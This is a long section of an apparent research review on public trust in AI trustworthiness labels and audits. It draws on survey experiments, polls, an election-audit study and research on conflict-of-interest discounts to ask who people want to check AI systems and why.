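Ratings rose for both kinds of use once respondents learned that the systems had the label. The table's last column compares each rise with the largest possible rise, which is 100 minus the first average.

| Average rating out of 100 | Without label | With label | Rise | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 18% |
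| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 20% |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 | 16% |

Scharowski and colleagues emphasise that the label had a larger effect when the stakes were high (a medium effect) than when they were low (a small one). But people already trusted the low-stakes systems fairly well, so their ratings had less room to rise. The difference mostly disappears once the comparison allows for this. More people said they wanted a label for high-stakes uses (63%) than for low-stakes ones (22%), but that doesn't show that a label affects their trust more when the stakes are high.

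Trust in the high-stakes systems rose by nine points on average, but the change varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

The order of the questions may have exaggerated the label's effect. Everyone rated the systems first without the label and then with it, so respondents could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. Before the second rating, they were also asked directly whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI system's decision, and 71% said yes. Those respondents might have felt inconsistent if they then left their ratings unchanged. The researchers recognised that later studies should compare separate groups of people.

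Even when shown the label, only 55.3% of respondents thought it addressed their concerns about AI. Another 20.9% said it did not, and the rest gave no opinion. The interviews suggest one reason. The label dealt well with worries about personal data but gave no information about how often the system was right. One interviewee wanted to know whether an AI system gave the correct answer 99% of the time or only 80%.

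### Experiments with separate groups

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing the label to some people and not to others. They borrowed the Swiss study's invented hiring system and ran three experiments. The first two used volunteers recruited through social media and direct messages, most of them living in Germany and with an average age of about 28. The third had 846 participants from a panel chosen to resemble the British population by age, gender and ethnicity.

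The label raised trust in all three. In the British experiment, people rated the competence and reliability of the labelled system at 5.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.27 for the unlabelled one. The difference equals about 13 points on a 100-point scale, somewhat more than in Switzerland. Intention to use the system also rose, from 3.40 to 4.04. The stakes made no significant difference, which fits the suspicion that the Swiss difference arose largely because low-stakes systems had less room to improve.

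Part of the British effect may be a penalty for having no label. De Almeida and colleagues told everyone that some AI systems had received a trustworthiness label, and told the comparison group that theirs had not. The Swiss respondents gave their first ratings before they had seen any label, so nothing prompted them to rate a system lower for lacking one.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *In seal we trust?*. In their preregistered online study, seals generally had no effect on people's trust in AI systems, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. People who readily trust institutions may also trust AI more readily, so the seal may not explain all of that increase.

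The importance of the issuer could explain much of the disagreement between the studies. If some participants trust the issuer and others don't, the average effect of a seal can be close to zero. de Almeida and colleagues gave people good reasons to trust theirs, describing it as a foundation specialising in AI assessment, with a panel of experts applying criteria from a European Commission expert group. The Swiss study used a Swiss foundation's label on Swiss respondents, most of whom thought that a government or an NGO should award it.

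In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) tested more directly how much the issuer matters, using conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany. In these experiments, people judge options whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters. The choice of certifying organisation affected a system's perceived trustworthiness more than any other feature of the certificate. How often the system was certified and which criteria it had to meet mattered moderately, while self-certification and codes of conduct hardly mattered.

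Users' understanding of labels may also matter. Lins and Sunyaev (2023), in *Advancing the presentation of IS certifications*, attribute inconsistent findings about certificates for information systems partly to users' limited grasp of what the certificates are for. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted a seal to offer verification of the AI system, but they understood verification seals least. In the Swiss interviews, 11 of 12 people said that the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction".

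### Blind trust

A label that raises trust is good for end-users only if the product deserves that trust. Scharowski later included the label study in a dissertation about matching people's trust and distrust to an AI system's trustworthiness. The Swiss survey could not test whether the label improved this match, because the AI systems in it were invented and had no real error rates. Some interviewees warned that a label with no information about accuracy could lead to "blind trust".

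Some evidence suggests they were right. In their second experiment, de Almeida and colleagues compared a plain label with one that also listed seven European requirements for trustworthy AI. The list raised trust in the system's competence by another half point on the seven-point scale, but it included no measurement of how well the system had met the requirements. People responded to what looked like more information, although they had learned almost nothing new about the product.

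Most of the British focus-group participants were satisfied to know that a product was certified and did not want the details. Thinks Insight & Strategy found that they decided what to trust by quick signs, such as a familiar brand or the padlock that browsers show beside a web address. One woman said she would not use a website without the padlock, but it means only that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent shop can have one too. The reliance on brands also complicates the finding that people want independent certifiers, because trusting a brand is a way of taking the company's word for its own product. One man said that if he bought a phone from a brand he trusted, it would not occur to him to doubt it.

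Fake labels could exploit these habits. In Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem*, a survey of 1,560 British adults, 31.9% claimed to recognise at least one of three trust marks that the surveyors had made up. About 72% had never checked whether a mark was genuine or said they wouldn't know how. Amtivo sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in public worry about fake marks, but using invented marks is a good test. Scharowski and colleagues point to a real case, the European CE mark, which appears on some products that don't meet the standards it represents.

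Experience with a product can correct misplaced trust. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a 2026 experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people who were told the system was certified trusted it more (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). Once they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how well it worked. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, which lowered their trust. With unreliable systems, though, the certificate also made people more likely to follow the advice that was correct.

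This correction happens only if people see the mistakes. Someone who uses a route planner soon learns whether it works, but rejected job and loan applicants usually don't find out whether the software misjudged them. Labels are therefore most likely to produce lasting blind trust where the Swiss respondents most wanted them.

A label also does not show how good the audit was. Two products could carry the same label even if one was audited by an outside auditor with deep access and the other by an auditor who could only try the product out. If the same respected body awarded both labels, people who judge labels by who awards them would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

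The absence of a voluntary label is just as hard to interpret. Scharowski and colleagues point out that an unlabelled product may have failed its audit or never had one. Job applicants in New York face a similar problem when an employer has posted no bias audit. People may still judge a product by its missing label. In the British experiment, people who had seen a labelled system rated a second, unlabelled system 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. Such a penalty could encourage more developers to have an audit, but it would also hurt a small company that had a sound product but could not afford an audit or was still waiting for an auditor.

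Scharowski and colleagues recommend adding performance figures to labels or publishing them alongside. They also mention that other kinds of label use grades or colours. Unlike a plain pass mark, either would give people a reason to withhold trust when the results are poor. But a figure such as "95% accurate" could still mislead, because a good overall figure can hide poor results for one group, as with the face-analysis products. A label would therefore need to show results for different groups, which would soon make it as complicated as the reports it was meant to replace.

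Figures also go out of date. In the 2026 interviews that OwnYourAI summarises, lay users wanted certifiers to re-check AI systems every year, while experts wanted a check whenever the developer updated the system. The experts' approach suits AI better because a developer might update a chatbot dozens of times in the three years over which the Digital Trust Label requires two audits.

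## Polls and survey experiments on who should check AI

The Swiss researchers asked who should award a label, but not how much less people value an audit when a company audits itself. The closest test of that is an experiment with 3,002 people, presented at a Midwest Political Science Association conference. Participants gave companies credit for having their AI audited, but valued internal audits less than external ones.

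The abstract reports the direction of these effects but not their size, or whether people prefer a self-audit to no audit. Still, the study measured public opinion, whereas Verma and colleagues had no such measurement when they wrote that the public does not see internal audits as credible. The finding that self-audits are "valued less" is also a milder judgement than "not credible".

### How a conjoint experiment isolates the auditor

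The researchers varied the information that participants received and also ran a conjoint experiment. In a typical design, a participant reads descriptions of two invented companies side by side and picks one. A computer chooses each feature separately and at random, such as what the AI does, how big the company is and who audited it. Companies with an outside auditor are therefore, on average, no bigger or more useful than companies that audited themselves, so if participants pick them more often, the auditor must be the reason.

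Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers:

| Auditor | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |
| The company's own staff | 2,000 | 980 | 49% |
| An outside firm | 2,000 | 1,120 | 56% |

Researchers call each share in the last column a marginal mean. The difference between two marginal means is the average effect of changing that feature while the other features vary at random. In this example, an external audit raises a company's share by 11 percentage points compared with no audit, and a self-audit raises it by four, a little over a third as much.

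A weakness of the method is that participants guess at whatever the description leaves out. If it doesn't mention whether the auditor published the findings, people may assume that outsiders publish and employees don't, in which case part of their apparent preference for outsiders is a preference for publication. Researchers can separate the two by stating whether the findings were published and varying that independently of who did the audit.

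### What American pollsters asked

In 2025 Gallup and a technology think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company.

These shares add up to 157%, so many people chose more than one. At least 20% chose both experts and the government, because 72 and 48 add up to 120. By the same reasoning, at least 9% chose both experts and companies. However large the overlap between experts and the government was, the people who chose experts but not the government outnumbered those who chose the government but not experts by 24 percentage points. Brundage and colleagues cite recent polling as evidence that Americans prefer independent experts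 even to direct government testing, and Gallup's figures support that claim.

The figures are weaker evidence that people want outsiders to replace insiders. Respondents who chose both experts and companies were asking for both external and internal audits. That is sensible, since employees see more and outsiders are freer to speak. Only 5% of the Swiss respondents named a company, but they were asked who should award a label, whereas Gallup's respondents could choose companies along with other groups.

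Gallup also asked who should write the rules for AI, and 16% said each company should write its own. More than twice as many people accepted companies testing their own systems. Illinois's law on frontier developers takes roughly the opposite approach, requiring an outside auditor but letting the developer write the safety plan that the auditor checks.

Four other organisations have polled Americans on related questions since then, each with its own wording:

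- The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, who read arguments for and against each proposal before answering.
- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers 1,690 adults. Verasight is a polling company and sponsored the survey itself.
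- The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people sign up to join.
- Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a national survey from spring 2026. Fathom is a non-profit that philanthropists fund, and it takes no corporate donations.

Fathom has taken a side on this subject. It used the results to argue for giving third-party experts a meaningful part in AI oversight. It also promoted them in *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* while state lawmakers were considering a system of independent verification.

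| Survey | The job in question | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues (Switzerland) | Award a label | Open answer | Government 49%, NGO 37%, company 5% |
| Vigers and Lall | Test AI before release | Several answers allowed | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Fathom | Lead or govern AI | Each group rated for trust | Independent experts 71%, tech companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
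| Program for Public Consultation | Audit AI already in use and order repairs | For or against a government audit | 78% for |
| Verasight | Review the most powerful AI before release | For or against an independent review | 89% for |
| Verasight | Judge whether a model is safe | Government, the company (Anthropic) or no opinion | Government 30%, company 14%, no opinion 56% |
| AI Policy Institute | Lead on safety standards | Government, companies or not sure | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |

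### Why the government comes first in some surveys and not in others

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from differences in the options each survey offered. The Maryland researchers and the AI Policy Institute didn't include independent experts as an option, so their results show only that people prefer a government check to no check, or to leaving things to companies. These results are compatible with Gallup's, because a person could support a government audit in the Maryland survey, choose the government over companies in the Institute's, and still tell Gallup that independent experts should do the testing.

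The Institute's own survey shows how much the alternative can matter. In it, 57% of voters chose a ban on local data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, when the alternative was to allow them with no rules specific to AI. Only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was to allow them with safety rules.

The wording also favors "independent experts", which describes people as competent and impartial, while "the government" only names an institution. A government can employ independent experts, and the US standards agency that tests face-recognition software does something close to that. Answers may also depend on which part of the government respondents have in mind. Fathom found that 51% trusted federal agencies but only 37% trusted elected officials, two groups that other pollsters combine as "the government".

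The Swiss respondents had to come up with their own answers, and "independent experts" is not a specific body that could run a label. The closest answers were NGOs and a mixed category that included ethics committees and consumer-protection bodies. Together these made up 46% of answers, against 49% for the government, so the government's clear lead depends partly on how one groups the answers. Swiss and American attitudes to government may also differ, and awarding a label sounds more official than running tests.

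Poll results also depend on whether people can answer "not sure". In Verasight's poll, 89% favoured independent review and 11% opposed it, with nobody undecided. But when the same people were asked who should decide whether a model was safe, and could say they didn't know enough to judge, 56% did so. Support for independent review is probably broad but not very deep, and many supporters may not have a particular reviewer in mind.

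A researcher can make the auditor more concrete by naming one. Kieslich and Lünich (2024), in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, surveyed 983 Germans about police software that identifies people from camera footage. They asked whether police should have to commission "independent testing companies (e.g. TÜV)" to examine its dangers before using it. TÜV organisations inspect Germans' cars, so respondents could picture such an audit. Because the police would commission it, this would be a contracted audit, which many people distrust even though a poll question can call it "independent".

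Kieslich and Lünich also found that people who trusted the police or AI were noticeably less likely to want a ban on the software, but their trust made no significant difference to whether they wanted such an audit. An audit seems to appeal both to people who expect it to find problems and to people who expect it to find none. The sample was not representative of Germany, but this matters less for comparing groups than for estimating overall support.

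### Regulating AI, running it and auditing it

Several surveys that look relevant are about regulating AI rather than auditing it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either the government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

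Participants chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. They favored government over company authority by only about three points. If everybody had cared only about who was in charge, that gap would have been 50 points or more.

This preference also varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States favoured government authority, Brazilians slightly favoured the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Respondents across the seven countries combined had no clear preference for AI in the workplace, which includes hiring software, the subject of New York City's audit law.

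The AI Policy Institute found that Americans prefer government-led standards by 62% to 24%, a much wider margin than Lundgren and Tallberg's three-point gap. The Institute asked only about that choice, while Lundgren and Tallberg made people weigh it against safety. Many respondents may prefer the government when asked directly, yet accept a company-run scheme if it puts safety first. The two surveys also covered different countries.

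Neither result settles who should do the audits. Lundgren and Tallberg did not give respondents the option of an independent auditor, and a regulator can have others do the inspections. The European Union, for example, regulates large online platforms but has private firms audit them. Someone who wants the government to make the rules could be content with that arrangement.

In spring 2025, the think tank RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, a question further removed from auditing (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The most popular single answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a public-private or multinational partnership.

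Sargent and colleagues present these answers as preferences about oversight, and argue that the public finds it easier to think about who should run AI than about structures of governance. That may be true, but people often want one organisation to run a system and another to check it. Even a partnership of several governments is doing an internal audit if it audits a system it operates. Respondents who would trust one to run advanced AI might still want somebody else to inspect the system.

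The researchers interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it could have trusted none of the candidates, and they might be the most in favour of outside checks. In a separate question, 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at six or more out of ten. The question gave the US government and non-profit organisations as examples of overseers, so the answers show strong support for oversight but not which overseer respondents prefer.

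### What makes people believe an election audit

Polls show whom people would choose as an auditor, but not what makes them believe a finished audit. The best experiment on that question is about elections. Many American states check election results by recounting a sample of ballots. In a 2023 working paper, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues tested on 2,000 Americans which features of these audits reassure voters.

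In a conjoint experiment, participants saw two invented counties and chose the one whose result they trusted more. Publication was a separate feature from the auditor, so their effects can be distinguished.

| Feature | Versions | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the results | Posted publicly, given to the media, or not shared | The largest effect: public posting raised confidence most, and secrecy lowered it |
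| Who did the audit | Local officials, state officials or an outside contractor | The contractor raised confidence, while officials made no clear difference |
| Share of votes audited | 1%, 5% or 10% | Larger samples raised confidence |
| Difference from the first count | 0, 10 or 100 ballots | No consistent effect |

Whether an audit was published therefore mattered more than who did it, and who did it mattered more than how many errors it found. If people judge AI audits the same way, a company could be more widely believed if it published an internal audit than if it hired an outside firm and kept the report private. The experiment measured only the average effect of each feature, so it doesn't prove that people believe a published audit by officials more than a secret one by a contractor, though the sizes of the effects suggest they do.

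Unlike the Swiss respondents, people in the election experiment were told how large a sample the auditors had examined, and they gave more credit to auditors who had examined more. People might respond similarly to an AI label that disclosed how much access the auditor had. In the Maryland survey, 74% of respondents favoured requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes important decisions about people. Support was this high even though a majority of respondents were convinced by the argument that such a rule would violate companies' privacy.

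People may still care what an audit finds. A difference of 100 ballots is large for an election audit, but it seldom changes the winner, so voters could sensibly ignore it. An AI audit has no separate outcome, like the winner of an election, that stays the same despite the finding. If an auditor finds that a hiring tool passes women half as often as men, that finding is the main result.

In a simpler test, Jaffe and colleagues also told some participants that an audit had confirmed the result of a presidential election. This alone did not measurably raise confidence. Adding that the audit had changed the vote total by 0.02%, or even by 1%, slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, but not confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. Participants may have found a specific error more reassuring than a bare statement that the audit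 had confirmed the result. That would support putting audit results on a label, but the effect was small and appeared in only one of three measures.

Republicans and independents strongly preferred an outside contractor, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to two reviews of the 2020 presidential election that became bitterly partisan. Republican lawmakers in Arizona hired a security company called Cyber Ninjas, and the Republican speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly hired a former judge.

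Respondents were not told who had chosen or paid the contractor in the invented counties, and Democrats apparently filled that in from memory. Few people have similar memories of AI auditors yet, but one notorious audit could change what many people take "independent" to mean.

### How much a conflict of interest costs

Conflicts of interest involving money or control can also lower people's trust in a finding. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, measured this effect for academic research among economists and a representative sample of Americans. Participants read a paper's main finding and rated how much they believed it. They then learned something about its author or data and reported how this changed their belief. Learning of a conflict of interest lowered trust by 28% on average, but some conflicts reduced it far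 more than others.

| What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| A company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results | −52% |
| The author had received $1 million in consulting fees | −44% |
| The author had received $10,000 in consulting fees | −37% |
| The data were proprietary | −20% |
| The data were public | +4% |
| A company supplied the data but gave up the right to review the paper | +12% |

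Multiplying the fee by a hundred lowered trust by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that readers worry less about authors selling their conclusions than about authors persuading themselves of what suits a sponsor. The company's right to review the results reduced trust more than either fee did.

Some AI audits have terms similar to those in this experiment, although the experiment was about academic papers, not audits. METR took no fee for its assessment of Anthropic, but it depended on Anthropic's data and had to let the company redact its report. If people reacted to audits as they did to the papers, those terms could reduce trust in METR more than a payment would. Pymetrics paid its auditors but gave them the final say over what they published, so people might trust that audit more than the fee suggests.

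The fall of 28% probably understates how much less a conflicted paper is worth to readers, because people who read a finding already suspect that its author might have a conflict. Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts in 39% of the papers that a leading economics journal published between 2019 and 2023. Suppose readers expect that rate, and set their trust before any disclosure at 100. Trust falls to 72 once they learn of a conflict. If *T* is their trust in a paper that they know to be free of conflicts, then

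100 = 0.39 × 72 + 0.61 × *T*

which makes *T* about 118. A conflicted paper is then worth 72/118, or 61%, as much as a clean one. Barrios and colleagues get the same result from a fuller model, and call the missing 39% the conflict-of-interest discount.

The calculation also shows that auditors with conflicts of interest can reduce trust in those without them. If the public can't tell the two apart, an auditor without a conflict gets a trust of 100 when 118 would be fair. Disclosure would help only if people believed it, and just 2% of the economists in the survey thought their colleagues disclosed conflicts properly.

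Some of this distrust is deserved. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. The difference was much smaller for randomised trials than for observational studies, which give researchers more freedom in how they analyse the data. The same may hold for AI audits, because a sponsor has less room to influence a fixed calculation, such as New York City's impact ratio, than a broad review like the one HireVue commissioned.

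The experiment may exaggerate how strongly people react to conflicts of interest in ordinary life. The researchers told participants at the start that the study was about such conflicts, and then asked whether each one had changed their minds. Readers of a real paper rarely get such a prompt, and users of an AI product are even less likely to learn who paid its auditor.

### What people do

Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 adults in June, found that Americans' use of AI had risen significantly in a year while their trust in it stayed low and largely unchanged. In Gallup's 2025 survey, only 46% of AI users trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions. The other users either distrusted it or were unsure.

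People who use AI despite distrusting it may have good reasons. A person can use a chatbot to draft an email without trusting it to choose between job applicants, and an employee may have to use whatever software the employer provides. But people who use AI they distrust may also use a product that no outsider has audited, even after telling a pollster that outsiders should test it. Job applicants have even less chance to act on a preference for outside testing, because the employer picks the software.

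Some pollsters try to make stated preferences more realistic by mentioning a downside. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Fathom found that 86% still considered trust and verification important "even if it slows innovation". These answers show that most people remain supportive when the question raises an obvious objection. However, the downside in both questions falls on companies or the country as a whole. Asking people whether they would pay two dollars more a month for an audited chatbot would be a harder test, and actually charging them would be harder still.

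The British focus groups suggest another reason people might not pay. Thinks Insight & Strategy found that participants worried more about the effects of how people use AI, such as widespread job losses, than about faults in the technology, such as bias. An auditor can measure bias in a hiring tool but cannot promise that recruiters will keep their jobs. People may want independent audits even if those audits do not address what worries them most.

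The best comparison of what people say with what they do comes from medicine. Barrios and colleagues cite a study by Leuz and colleagues (2023) of a database of important new research selected for family doctors. Papers that disclosed an author's conflict of interest were 7% to 16.5% less likely to be selected. That drop is less than half the 39% discount in the survey of economists and the public. Barrios and colleagues think the database understates doctors' distrust, because they may hesitate to snub a powerful colleague.

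End-users of AI have no such colleague to worry about, but they have other reasons to overlook a conflict, such as price, habit and convenience. An AI company could measure how much the type of audit matters alongside these by offering customers the same product, telling each at random about either an internal or an external audit, and recording who signs up and who stays. It would have to commission both audits and describe each one truthfully. The results would show whether the preference for outsiders in the 3,002-person experiment carries over to products people use.
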